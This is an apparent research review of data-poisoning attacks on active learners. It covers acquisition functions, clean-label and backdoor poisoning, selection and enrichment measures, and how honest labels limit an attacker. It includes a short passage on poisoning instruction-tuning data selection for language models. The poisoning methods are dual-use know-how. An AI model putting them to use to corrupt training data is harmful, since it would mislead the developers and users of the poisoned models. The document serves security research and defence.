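# Poisoning an active learner: why malicious samples must be both chosen for labelling and harmful once labelled

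## How an active learner chooses its data, and how ordinary poisoning works

Active learning is a way of training a machine-learning model when unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are expensive. The model picks a small number of samples, and an annotator (a person or some other process) labels only those. Data poisoning is an attack on training in which someone slips malicious samples into the data so that the finished model misbehaves. Unlike a model that trains on everything it receives, an active learner is affected by a poison sample (one that the attacker made or altered) only if it picks that sample from a large store of unlabelled data. The sample must then do damage under a label that the attacker usually doesn't control.

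Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, concluded that poisoning an active learner is harder than poisoning a conventional learner, which has no selection step, because the attacker must both increase the trained model's errors and raise the cost of labelling. Whether it is harder depends a good deal on how the selection step works, which can vary considerably.

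### The loop

The argument for active learning is that labelling data takes a lot of time. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites an estimate that marking up speech word by word takes ten times as long as the recording, and marking up individual speech sounds takes 400 times as long. A trained linguist would therefore need nearly seven hours to mark up the individual sounds in one minute of audio.

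An active learner starts by training a model on a small labelled set. In *Adversarial Learning*, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) trained their first model on ten labelled points. The model then scores each sample in the pool of unlabelled data using an acquisition function, which estimates how useful a label for that sample would be. The best-scoring samples go to the annotator, which many papers call an "oracle" whether or not it is human. The newly labelled samples join the training set, the model trains again, and it scores what remains of the pool. This repeats until the labelling budget runs out or accuracy levels off.

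The number of samples labelled per round varies. Miller and colleagues labelled one sample at a time and retrained after each. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) sends 100 documents per round to the annotator, while *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) labels 1% of the pool per round and stops at 10%. Retraining changes the scores, so a sample that ranks near the top in the first round may be far down the ranking by the fifth, because the model has learned to handle samples like it.

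Settles illustrates the gain from active selection with a toy data set of 400 points in two overlapping clouds. A simple classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labelled points got 70% of the remaining points right. When the model chose the 30 points, concentrated near its dividing line between the clouds, it got 90% right. On the real task of telling baseball posts from hockey posts, accuracy after 30 new labels was 81% with active selection and 73% with random selection.

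The advantage can be much smaller than that. In one comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), random choice reached 61.9% accuracy by the end of the labelling budget, while two standard acquisition functions reached 63.4%. Settles also lists studies in which active learning did worse than random choice, and concedes that publication bias may make the other results look better than they should.

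The learner described so far ranks a whole pool of samples before choosing which to label. Other systems work on a stream, where samples arrive one by one and the learner immediately decides whether to request a label or discard the sample, typically by comparing its score with a threshold. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes the pool version as one of the most widely adopted, and it is the version that matters most in this report. The attacker's task differs slightly between the two, because a poison sample in a pool has to outrank competing samples, while one in a stream only has to pass the threshold.

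### Scoring the pool

The commonest acquisition functions measure the model's uncertainty. Write P(y | x) for the probability that the current model gives to label y for sample x, and let ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ be the most probable and second most probable labels. Settles gives three scores:

- Least confidence chooses the sample with the largest value of 1 − P(ŷ₁ | x).
- Margin chooses the sample with the smallest value of P(ŷ₁ | x) − P(ŷ₂ | x).
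- Entropy chooses the sample with the largest value of −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x), where the sum runs over all possible labels.

They can give different results when there are three or more classes. Suppose a model sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses, and the budget allows only one of two candidates to be labelled.

| | Sample A | Sample B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(cat), P(dog), P(horse) | 0.49, 0.48, 0.03 | 0.52, 0.24, 0.24 | |
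| Least confidence (higher wins) | 0.51 | 0.48 | A |
| Margin (lower wins) | 0.01 | 0.28 | A |
| Entropy, natural logarithm (higher wins) | 0.81 | 1.03 | B |

For sample A, the model gives cat and dog about the same probability and horse almost none. For sample B, one label is clearly the most likely, but the model hasn't ruled out any of the others. Entropy measures the spread over all the labels, so it selects B. Margin compares only the top two labels and selects A. Least confidence also selects A, but this choice is rather fragile because it depends only on the top label. If B's probabilities were 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, least confidence would switch to B (0.55 against 0.51), while margin would still select A.

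With only two classes the disagreement disappears, and all three scores choose the sample whose probability is closest to 0.5. Similarly, with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest gap it can find, the learner chooses the sample nearest to the dividing boundary. Settles reports mixed results from comparisons of the three scores and suspects that the best one depends on the application. None has displaced the others since, and *TypiCore* (2026) still presents all three as the uncertainty-based methods. The scores take little computation and need only the model's output for the sample in question, which is convenient both for a developer and for an attacker who can see those outputs.

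A known weakness of uncertainty-based selection is that it can choose outliers. A sample can lie exactly on the model's boundary but resemble nothing else in the data, so its label improves the model little. One remedy is to multiply the uncertainty score by the sample's average similarity to the rest of the pool, so that ambiguous samples in crowded regions score higher than ambiguous outliers. Diversity-based selection goes further by choosing samples that differ from one another and from those already labelled, and that together represent the pool. Hybrid methods combine diversity with uncertainty. When a sample's score depends on the rest of the pool, planted samples can shift the scores of their neighbours, even if the planted samples are never labelled.

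Expected-utility selection chooses samples by estimating how their labels would affect the model. Miller and colleagues tested a version of it on an SVM that had to tell handwritten fives from handwritten sixes. For each candidate, the program updates the model as if the annotator had answered "five", then measures how much probability the updated model puts on the correct labels across the data. It does the same for "six". It then averages the two results, weighted by how probable the current model makes each answer, and selects the candidate with the highest average. Most of the data have no labels yet, so for those the program uses the current model's probabilities in place of the correct labels.

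This comes closer than uncertainty to what the developer cares about, but it is slow. In the experiments of Miller and colleagues, with 190 candidates and two possible labels, choosing a single sample took 380 trial updates. It was also biased in their tests, drawing many samples from one class, and in the long run it settled on a worse boundary than the alternatives.

Random selection is the baseline for all of these. It ignores the model, so an attacker cannot influence it by shaping samples. If 1% of the pool is poison, about 1% of the labelled samples will be too. Every other acquisition function can raise or lower that share. Developers can also select samples for goals other than accuracy. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) lists criteria of practical interest that include the most outlying sample, which might belong to an unknown class, and the sample most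 likely to belong to a category the analyst is looking for. A poison sample that suits one of these criteria may be useless against another.

### Poisoning a learner that trains on everything

A conventional learner has no such filter. Everything in the training set shapes the model, so the attacker's main practical problem is getting samples in. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. It also describes later real attempts, including one in which attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, which Google kept updating on newly received mail.

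The attacker often sets the labels as well, and NIST's taxonomy assumes this control in regular poisoning. Label flipping, the crudest method, requires only control over labels, because the attacker submits ordinary samples with wrong ones. An attacker who also chooses a sample's position can need far fewer samples. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recounts an experiment by Biggio and colleagues in which a single well-placed sample raised an SVM's error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. That attack required full knowledge of the learning algorithm and its training data, which few outsiders would have.

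Attacks also differ in their goals. Indiscriminate poisoning, also called "availability" poisoning, aims to cause as many errors as possible on ordinary inputs. In the classic case, described by Miller and colleagues, spam messages carried long lists of words that are common in legitimate mail. The spam filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate messages in huge numbers, although the contrived emails made up as little as 5% of its training data. NIST notes that routine performance monitoring usually catches damage on this scale.

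Targeted poisoning is harder to notice, because the attacker wants the model to get only a few particular inputs wrong, perhaps just one, and leaves the rest of its behaviour alone. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues showed in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) that one poison image can be enough when the developer reuses a pretrained network and trains only a small part on top. They needed about 50 when the whole network was trained. Overall accuracy stayed about the same in these attacks, so a developer who checks only that would see no sign of them.

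In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training samples, and the model learns to associate it with a label the attacker chose. The model then gives that label to any input that carries the trigger and treats other inputs normally. In BadNets, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2017 and NIST credits as the first attack of this type, the attacker put a small patch on some of the training images and changed their labels to the target class. A backdoor attack also requires the attacker to add the trigger to the input at the time of use. Because accuracy on clean inputs may not change at all, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) calls for measuring attack success rate, in effect the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label.

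BadNets would fail against a careful annotator, who would label the patched image correctly. Clean-label attacks avoid this problem because every poison sample has the label a careful annotator would give to what the sample appears to show.

A correctly labelled sample can still do harm. In the spam attack, the messages really were spam and were labelled as spam, but the other content in them caused the damage. With images, the extra content can be too faint for a person to notice, because a neural network converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and draws its boundaries among those. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) explains how Shafahi and colleagues make a poison image that is close to an ordinary training image in its pixels but close to the attacker's target in its features. If the ordinary image shows a dog and the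 target is one particular cat, the annotator correctly labels the poison image "dog", and the model learns that the region of feature space around that cat belongs to dogs.

Clean-label backdoors rely on the same difference between what people see and what the model computes. The attacker puts a faint trigger on images that already belong to the target class, so the annotator has no wrong label to correct, and the model may learn to associate the trigger with the class. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poison samples than backdoors with false labels, though they assume a more realistic attacker.

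An attacker who can set labels does not need this restraint against a conventional learner, which trains on the poison samples either way. Against an active learner, the attacker can no longer count on the samples being used or control their labels. In the set-up of Zhi and colleagues, nine-tenths of the pool never reaches an annotator, so poison samples in that portion never become training examples. Someone else labels the samples that are selected. In Müller and Böttinger's account, the attacker can add a small number of unlabelled samples to the pool but cannot falsify the annotator's labels. Miller and colleagues point out that an annotator who cannot tell what a sample shows may even reject it.

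## The attacker's two objectives and the constraints on them

Müller and Böttinger make the "harder" claim in one paragraph of their review of related work. They first say that the poison samples must damage the model and that the learner must select them for labelling. They then turn to the attacker's two aims, which concern test error and labelling cost. Poisoning an active learner is harder "in this sense", they write, because "two objectives have to be satisfied simultaneously". They argue this from the structure of the task. Their experiments compare poisoned active learners with clean ones and don't run the same attack on a conventional learner.

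In the paragraph, Müller and Böttinger treat two different pairs of requirements, damage plus selection and error plus cost, as one. They cite Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014), *Adversarial Active Learning* (a different Miller from the one behind *Adversarial Learning*), as an earlier attack that met both objectives, because the learner was very likely to choose the poisoned samples and then lost accuracy. That is evidence of selection and damage, but it doesn't show how many extra labels the developer had to buy.

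The second objective can be read as a precondition, because the poison can do almost no harm unless the learner selects it. Anyone who attacks an active learner must meet this condition, whatever their goal.

The other way is to count wasted labels as a harm in themselves, which gives the attacker a cost objective. An attacker who only wants a rival's labelling project to run over budget needs the learner to choose the poison, but the poison doesn't have to teach the model anything false.

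Some attackers want their samples selected but do not benefit from the extra cost. A backdoor attacker would prefer the model to learn at its normal pace, because unusually slow progress may prompt an inspection. Zhi and colleagues compared the accuracy of poisoned and unpoisoned learners on clean data, found no significant difference, and considered this a strength of the attack.

Some attackers want to raise the labelling cost, which is the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy. Getting poison samples selected contributes to this, since each one uses up a label. But the cost rises only if the poison sample teaches the model less than the clean sample it displaced. Miller and colleagues point out that when the model's boundary is already nearly right, honestly labelled poison on that boundary may even help refine it.

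### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Researchers usually write conventional poisoning as a two-level (or "bilevel") optimisation, in which one optimisation problem sits inside another. *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning* (2024), which turns poisoning to a defensive purpose, gives a compact version. In slightly different notation, the attacker chooses the poison P to

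maximise Loss(V, θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises Loss(D ∪ P, θ).

D is the clean training data, V is a separate set of clean data that stands in for the test data, and θ is the model's parameters. In the inner problem, the developer trains the model as usual on D and the poison P. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the P that gives the trained model the largest loss on V. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the usual solution method, which alternates between the two problems. The attacker trains a model on the current poison until it converges, adjusts the poison to do more damage to that model, and trains again.

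Other goals fit the same form. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces V with a few chosen inputs and the wrong labels the attacker wants the model to give them, and minimises the loss on those, so both levels are minimisations. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, uses a single two-level formulation for indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning.

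Even this version can seldom be solved exactly. In one case that Qiu reviews, the attacker only chooses which existing labels to flip, but an exact answer would require searching every possible subset of the training samples. The researchers instead flipped labels one at a time, taking the most damaging flip at each step.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) states an assumption that most formulations leave implicit: the developer trains on all the poison points because they have no prior knowledge of the attack. An active learner violates this assumption even when it knows nothing about the attack, because its labelling budget doesn't cover every sample.

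For an active learner, the inner problem becomes the labelling loop. In round t, Lₜ is the labelled set and Uₜ is the pool. The pool starts as the clean unlabelled samples plus P, whose samples now have no labels. Training gives θₜ, the θ that minimises Loss(Lₜ, θ). The learner then moves the b samples in Uₜ with the best acquisition scores a(x, θₜ) into the labelled set, each with the annotator's label h(x).

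After T rounds, the learner has used its budget of B = bT labels and trains a final model on the whole labelled set. An attacker with the error objective chooses P to maximise the final model's loss on V. An attacker with the cost objective chooses P to maximise the number of labels the learner needs to first reach a target accuracy on V. Under the honest-label condition, the attacker can choose x but not h.

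A poison sample now affects training only if the learner selects it. Suppose the learner takes 100 samples in a round and the hundredth-best score is 0.90. A poison sample that scores 0.91 contributes fully to training, while one that scores below 0.90 contributes nothing. Raising a sample's score from 0.80 to 0.89 therefore leaves the final loss unchanged, so the attacker can't use that loss to guide small improvements. Attackers tend to optimise a substitute that can improve gradually. Zhi and colleagues optimise the entropy score of each poison sample and rely on the trigger to cause the final damage.

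The edge also moves, because poison that enters in the first round changes θ₂ and therefore the score of everything still in the pool, including the rest of the poison. To solve the problem exactly, the attacker would have to simulate the entire loop, including the annotator, for each candidate P.

The attacker doesn't control the cut-off for selection, because clean samples compete for the same places. A poison image might rank near the top of a pool of clear photographs but low in a pool of blurred ones. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studies a related system, in which a program scores examples and keeps only the highest-scoring ones for fine-tuning a language model. The attacker in that study can score candidate samples on a copy of the selector to see which rank higher, but can't observe the actual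 cut-off, which depends on the clean data and the budget.

Ren and colleagues describe selection and harm as properties that "pull against each other". When they reshaped a harmful example to score better, the harmful content tended to be lost. Zhi and colleagues found a similar problem with images: adding the trigger could lower the model's uncertainty, making the image less likely to be selected.

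The two objectives don't always conflict, though. An SVM's boundary depends mostly on the training samples nearest to it, and uncertainty-based selection picks samples near the boundary. A sample that such a learner is likely to choose is therefore also well placed to move the boundary. This is presumably why *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* says that uncertainty-based selection "plays right into the adversary's hands".

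### The constraints

The attacker can add only a limited number of samples. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, notes that 1% of the data has been a standard limit in poisoning research for over ten years, and Zhi and colleagues keep to it, with poison at 0.5% or 1% of the pool. Müller and Böttinger also assume a "small number" of poison samples, although one of their experiments had only about eight clean samples for each poison sample. For an active learner, the share of the pool is somewhat misleading. A hundred poison samples are 1% of a pool of 10,000, but if the learner can request only 500 labels, they could use up a fifth of the labelling budget.

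The attacker doesn't set the labels, and *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* observes that researchers usually assume the annotator is accurate. A careless annotator would sometimes supply wrong labels without any effort from the attacker. Accurate labelling can also mean the attacker has to do some annotation. In the set-up of Zhi and colleagues, the incoming images have no labels, so the attacker has to search them by hand for some that belong to the target class.

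A poison sample also has to look plausible to whoever labels it. This is hard to achieve under uncertainty-based selection, because samples that confuse a good model often confuse people too. The attacker needs a sample that is ambiguous to the model but looks ordinary to a person. Miller and colleagues didn't impose this condition in their experiment on handwritten digits. Some of their poison images looked like a five and a six on top of each other, and the "annotator" was an SVM trained on the full data set, which always assigned a label. A human annotator might well have discarded those images.

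The annotator sees only the samples the learner selects, so poisoned samples that are not selected are unlikely to expose the attack.

The attacker's knowledge probably matters most. Cinà and colleagues divide it into knowledge of the training data, the model and the test inputs. A "white-box" attacker knows the whole system. A "black-box" attacker knows less, and in poisoning research mostly builds a substitute model, designs the poison against it, and hopes the poison also works on the real one. An active learner adds the acquisition function to the list, and the relevant model is the one in use when samples are selected, which may have been retrained several times since any version the attacker has seen.

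Researchers have made very different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Miller and colleagues criticise Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues for assuming an attacker who knows the exact classifier after every round of labelling and the true distribution of the data, which they call "wholly unrealistic" even for an insider. An outsider would have to reconstruct the classifier's boundary by sending the system many queries between rounds, and the number required grows with the number of features. Miller and colleagues' own attacker is only moderately weaker. It can access the labelled set, the pool and the current boundary, and can add a new sample in each round.

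By contrast, Müller and Böttinger's attacker knows neither the acquisition function nor the part of the model that the developer trains. The attack does depend on knowing the pretrained network that supplies the features. This is a fairly modest assumption, because developers often download a popular public one.

Zhi and colleagues give the attacker the full model, but they also tested poison designed against a different model from the one that would select it. Even if the two models differed only in their random starting point, and not in architecture, the poison was selected about as often as it would be by random choice. Standard techniques for making attacks transfer between models didn't help. The models performed similarly but were uncertain about different samples. A conventional learner would at least have trained on all of the poison, regardless of which model it was designed for.

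The remaining constraint is timing, because each retraining changes the scores. In one experiment by Zhi and colleagues with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, selection by entropy had picked 89.4% of the optimised poison after the first of ten rounds, and the figure was the same after the tenth. If the attacker can't add new samples later, the attack's success depends almost entirely on the first selection after the poison arrives.

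Mendez (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, a master's thesis from TU Delft, measured how much the selection step hinders the attacker by comparing poison placed in the pool before selection with poison added to samples the learner had already chosen. Poisoning after selection gave higher and steadier attack success on all three image data sets. On handwritten digits, one trigger worked on nearly 100% of test images when Mendez added it after selection, but its success rate fluctuated between about 60% and 100% when the poison was in the pool before selection. Mendez attributes the difference to the lack of any guarantee that the learner will pick the poison, and acknowledges that real attackers rarely have access to samples after selection.

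Even an attacker with that access is limited by which samples the learner chooses. When the labels were kept correct, Mendez could put the trigger only on samples from the target class that the learner had chosen, and there were sometimes too few of them. The shortage was worst on a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes.

The table compares the attacker's position against the two kinds of learner.

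| | Conventional learner | Active learner |
|---|---|---|
| Poison samples that affect training | All of them | Those the learner selects |
| Source of the labels | Often the attacker | The annotator |
| Human inspection | Varies, sometimes none | Every selected sample, and none of the others |
| Result of a slightly weaker poison sample | Slightly less damage | Possibly no damage, if the score drops below the cut-off |
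| Useful knowledge | The model and its training data | Also the acquisition function and the state of the model at selection |
| Deadline | Before training | Before a round in which the poison still scores well |
| Share of poison in the training data | Set by the number of samples added | Anywhere from zero to nearly everything |
| Extra labelling cost | At most one label per poison sample | Potentially many more, if the poison slows learning |

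### Unlabelled poison that needs no selection

The lack of labels alone does not explain the attacker's difficulties. Semi-supervised learning also combines a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one, but it has no annotator. Instead, the model guesses a label for each unlabelled sample and trains on these guesses, which improve as training goes on.

Carlini showed that an attacker who controls 0.1% of the unlabelled data can make a semi-supervised model give one particular image a chosen wrong label. The poison was a series of images that changed gradually from a correctly labelled example of the desired class into the target image. The model labelled the first image correctly, extended that label to the next because the two were so similar, and continued along the series until it had mislabelled the target. According to Carlini, clean-label attacks on fully supervised models needed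 to poison 1% of the labelled data for the same result.

Unlabelled poison can be more efficient than poison with honest labels. When a model trains on unlabelled data, the attacker doesn't need to persuade an annotator, and nobody reviews the samples, since review would defeat the purpose of using unlabelled data. An active learner, by contrast, has a person label a few samples and ignores the rest.

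Some semi-supervised methods also have a threshold, but it favours samples the model is confident about. One method that Carlini tested treats an unlabelled sample as labelled only once the model's confidence in its guess reaches 0.95, and uncertainty-based selection would rank that sample near the bottom. Poison built for one kind of system is therefore likely to fail in the other, and Carlini's 0.1% can't be used to estimate how much poison an attacker would need against active learning.

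### Selection rate and enrichment factor

Two measures describe how selection affects the poison. Ren and colleagues use both, though they call the first "survival". Suppose a pool of N samples contains m poison samples, and a learner with a budget of B labels selects s poison samples in total.

- The selection rate is s/m, the share of the poison that the learner chooses.
- The enrichment factor is E = (s/B) / (m/N), the share of poison among the chosen samples divided by its share in the pool.

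Random choice gives an enrichment factor of 1 on average. Selection has concentrated the poison if the factor is above 1 and diluted it if the factor is below 1. Rearranging gives E = (s/m) × (N/B), so for a given pool and budget the enrichment factor is proportional to the selection rate.

There is a limit to how far selection can concentrate the poison. The learner can't choose more poison samples than the pool contains, so s ≤ m, and putting s = m into the formula gives E ≤ N/B. It also can't choose more samples than it has labels for, so s ≤ B, and putting s = B into the formula gives E ≤ N/m. Both limits always apply, and therefore

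E ≤ min(N/B, N/m).

If there are fewer poison samples than labels in the budget, N/B is smaller than N/m, and the learner reaches it by choosing every poison sample. If there are more, N/m is smaller, and the learner reaches it by using every label on poison.

In an invented example, a pool of N = 10,000 samples contains m = 100 poison samples (1%), and the budget is B = 500 labels. The enrichment factor can't exceed 20, the smaller of N/B = 20 and N/m = 100.

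| Outcome for the attacker | Poison samples chosen | Selection rate | Poison among chosen samples | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (average) | 5 | 5% | 1% | 1 |
| Failed selection | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Perfect selection | 100 | 100% | 20% | 20 |

A conventional learner that labelled and trained on the whole pool would have 1% poison in its training data. The active learner can end up with none, which is a better result for the developer than random selection would give. It can also end up with 20%, if it selects all 100 poison samples and only 400 of the 9,900 clean ones. The "harder" claim accounts only for the selection step's ability to block poison, but that step also discards most of the clean data that would otherwise dilute the poison.

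If the attacker could add 1,000 poison samples to a pool of the same total size, the limit would fall to N/m = 10. With perfect selection, all 500 labels would then go to poison samples, and the model would learn nothing from clean data beyond its starting set. This outcome is worse for the developer even though the enrichment is half as large, so the enrichment factor should always be read together with the share of poison among the chosen samples.

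Ren and colleagues write the same quantity in terms of two rates. If r = m/N is the share of poison in the pool, Sₚ is the selection rate for poison and S꜀ is the selection rate for clean samples, then

E = Sₚ / (r Sₚ + (1 − r) S꜀).

The denominator is the overall share of the pool that the learner selects, B/N. In the example with perfect selection, Sₚ is 1 and S꜀ is 400/9,900, or about 0.04, so the denominator is 0.05 and E is 20, as before. Selection concentrates poison exactly when the learner picks poison at a higher rate than clean samples. This depends on the shares of poison and clean samples that score above the cut-off, not on the average score or how convincing the poison looks in absolute terms.

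Measured enrichment factors fall on both sides of 1. Zhi and colleagues label 10% of the pool in total, so their factor can't exceed 10 over a full run. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, they tested a learner that selects samples by entropy score. When they hadn't optimised the poison for selection, the learner chose 2% of the samples carrying one of their triggers. This gives an enrichment factor of 0.2, so the attacker would have done better against random choice. After optimisation, the learner chose 62.2%, a factor of about 6.2.

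The enrichment factor also depends on when one measures it. The 89.4% selection rate on CIFAR-10 gives a factor of 8.9 over all ten rounds. But the learner chose that poison in the first round, when it had labelled only 1% of the pool, and the factor at that point was 89. Poison was 0.5% of the pool and about 45% of the first batch sent to the annotator. Later batches diluted it to about 4.5% of the newly labelled data by the end of the run.

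A single selector can also concentrate one kind of poison and exclude another. Ren and colleagues tested one that favours examples that are difficult for a language model. The examples it selected had 6.07 times the original concentration of poison designed to make the model refuse harmless requests, but included none of the poison that contained insecure code.

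## Raising labelling cost without lasting error

A learner can select every poison sample and still end up with a good model. Uncertainty-based selection picks samples whose labels the model can't predict, and a correct label for such a sample usually gives the model new information. The uncertainty that gets a poison sample selected can therefore also make its label useful to the developer.

### Searching for a threshold

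Suppose each sample is a number between 0 and 1. The correct label is "negative" below 0.6 and "positive" from 0.6 upwards. The learner starts with the correct labels for 0 and 1 and the correct assumption that a single threshold separates the two classes, but not the threshold's location.

The learner keeps a search interval from the largest number labelled negative to the smallest number labelled positive. It sets its own threshold in the middle of the interval and requests a label for the sample in the pool nearest that threshold, where it is least certain. If the pool has a sample at every midpoint, the first five labels are as follows.

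| Label | Sample | Honest answer | Search interval afterwards | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Negative | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Positive | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Positive | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | Negative | 0.5625 to 0.625 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.59375 | Negative | 0.59375 to 0.625 | 0.03125 |

Each label halves the interval, so ten labels narrow it to less than 0.001. A learner that chose samples at random would need about 2,000 labels to get an interval that narrow on average.

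An attacker who adds one sample at 0.05 and labels it "positive" would badly damage some conventional learners. If the learner puts its threshold at the smallest number labelled positive in the training data, the threshold drops to 0.05 and the model gets everything from 0.05 to 0.6 wrong, which is 55% of the range. A learner that minimises its training mistakes would ignore a single odd sample, so the attacker would need many of them. The active learner never requests a label for 0.05, because its first label places the threshold above 0.5, so 0.05 can only be negative.

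The attacker has to plant a sample near the middle of the interval instead. If the interval runs from 0.5 to 1 and the attacker plants a sample at 0.75, the learner picks it, the annotator correctly labels it positive, and the interval's width halves to 0.25. If the nearest clean sample was at 0.9, the attacker has probably helped the learner, because labelling that sample could have left an interval as wide as 0.4.

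This holds for any numbers. If the interval has width w and the learner buys a label for a sample at distance d from the middle, an honest answer leaves an interval no wider than w/2 + d. The learner picks a poison sample over the clean ones only if it is at least as close to the middle, so the poison guarantees at least as much progress in that round as any clean sample. Planting copies doesn't help the attacker either, because once 0.75 has a label, the learner knows the label of every copy. In this example, Müller and Böttinger are right that an active learner is harder to poison, since any sample that passes the selection step is useful to the learner.

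### Honest labels never rule out the correct rule

Much of this carries over to more complicated models, provided that some rule the model could learn fits every honest label. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) use two standard terms in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*. The version space is the set of rules that fit all the labels so far, and the disagreement region is the set of samples on which those rules give different answers. In the threshold example, the version space contains every threshold in the search interval, and the disagreement region is the interval itself.

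The correct rule starts out in the version space, and an honest label always agrees with it, so an honest label can't remove it, whoever supplied the sample. The label removes at least one wrong rule if the sample lies in the disagreement region, and changes nothing otherwise. An attacker who adds honestly labelled samples can therefore remove only wrong rules. The attacker can slow the learner down by making it use labels on samples that eliminate very few rules, but can't permanently steer it away from the correct one.

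This argument does not limit how long the delay can last. A model with continuous parameters has infinitely many wrong rules, and in every round an attacker with an endless supply of samples might find one whose label rules out only a small fraction of them.

Blum and colleagues show that honestly labelled poison can still cause a mistake on an input the attacker has picked, even though it can't raise a conventional learner's overall error rate by much when some rule fits all the data. In one of their examples, every number's true label is negative, but the learner looks for an interval of positives and guesses the longest one that contains no known negative. To get a particular number misclassified, the attacker adds correctly labelled negatives everywhere else until the gap around that number is the longest. A learner that guesses the shortest interval consistent with the data isn't vulnerable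 to this. When the rule is a threshold, such an attack can do little, because it can only change predictions inside the disagreement region, which is small once the learner has a reasonable amount of data.

### When a delay becomes an error

Blum and colleagues consider an attacker who can add samples to the training data but can't remove any. When an active learner has a fixed labelling budget, however, adding poison also removes clean data in effect, because each poisoned sample the learner labels takes the place of a clean one.

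Suppose a model's error falls to 10% after 100 useful labels and 5% after 200. The developer has budgeted for 200 labels, but the learner selects 100 poison samples, which are labelled correctly but do not improve the model. If the developer stops at 200 labels, the error is 10% instead of 5%. Reaching 5% would take 300 labels. The same attack therefore either leaves the model with a higher error or raises the labelling cost, depending on whether the developer keeps to the budget.

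This weakens the idea that the attacker must satisfy two separate objectives. Under a fixed budget, wasting labels is enough to raise the error, as long as the model would otherwise still have been improving. Late in a project, it may barely be improving. If the last 100 labels would have cut the error only from 5% to 4.9%, wasting them costs money but hardly affects the model. But the loss can exceed one label per poison sample if the poison changes the model so that it selects less useful clean samples next.

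Theoretical work can easily overlook this cost. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) studies a learner that receives samples one at a time and either predicts a label or abstains. An attacker can insert any number of correctly labelled samples into the stream. Heinzler counts every wrong prediction against the learner, but counts an abstention only if the attacker did not insert the sample, because otherwise the penalty could grow in proportion to the number of insertions. The learner also sees the correct label after every round for free. A developer who sends each uncertain sample to a paid annotator has to pay for poison and clean samples alike.

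### The attacks of 2012 and 2014

Researchers studied attacks on labelling cost alone well before Müller and Böttinger's paper. Zhao, Long and colleagues (2012), in *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment*, treated the contest between attacker and learner as a game and proposed an "adding attack" and a "deleting attack". They focused on uses such as intrusion detection and spam filtering, where someone has a motive to interfere with the data. In their experiments, both attacks reduced the sampling efficiency of an active learner built on naive Bayes, a simple classifier common in spam filters. Sampling efficiency is in effect how much the model gains per label, so an attack can lower it without making the final model worse.

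Deleting samples can cause permanent error even when every label is honest, which adding samples can't do. In the threshold example, suppose the attacker removes every sample between 0.55 and 0.95 from the pool. The learner can still get labels for 0.55 (negative) and 0.95 (positive), and it then sets its threshold halfway between them, at 0.75. It gets everything from 0.6 to 0.75 wrong, and more labelling won't help because the pool has no samples left in that gap. Deletion requires access to samples that other people contributed, though, and Müller and Böttinger's attacker can only add samples.

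The 2014 paper by Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, which Müller and Böttinger cite as an attack that met both objectives, is harder to classify. In the abstract, they call it an "open problem paper" and argue that security systems particularly need active learning, because attackers keep changing their methods and the systems constantly need labels for new material. They then discuss the weaknesses that active learning introduces or worsens, and present a software testbed for studying them.

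Later researchers disagree about whether the paper demonstrated an attack. Müller and Böttinger credit it with one, "albeit with some constraints", while others say it only raised the possibility. Miller and colleagues, who reused its two-dimensional test problem in 2017, describe the method in more detail. In their account, the attacker adds one sample per round near an SVM's current boundary, each time choosing the sample whose label would reduce accuracy the most. If that is right, the 2014 paper contained a working attack, but on a toy problem and with a simulated annotator, which may be why descriptions of it differ so much.

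Researchers also disagree about whether the attack needed wrong labels. Where two classes overlap, one can reasonably simulate an honest annotator either by always giving the more probable class or by drawing a label at random according to the true odds. Miller and colleagues concluded that the 2014 simulation did neither. They found the paper not very clear on this point, but thought that the annotator may have mislabelled the attacker's samples and that this was "crucial to the success of the attack". They considered frequent mislabelling unrealistic. Two of them took a milder view in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), writing that the 2014 attack works if the labels are "somewhat noisy (adversarial)" and calling this a reasonable assumption when the annotator is unreliable or an insider.

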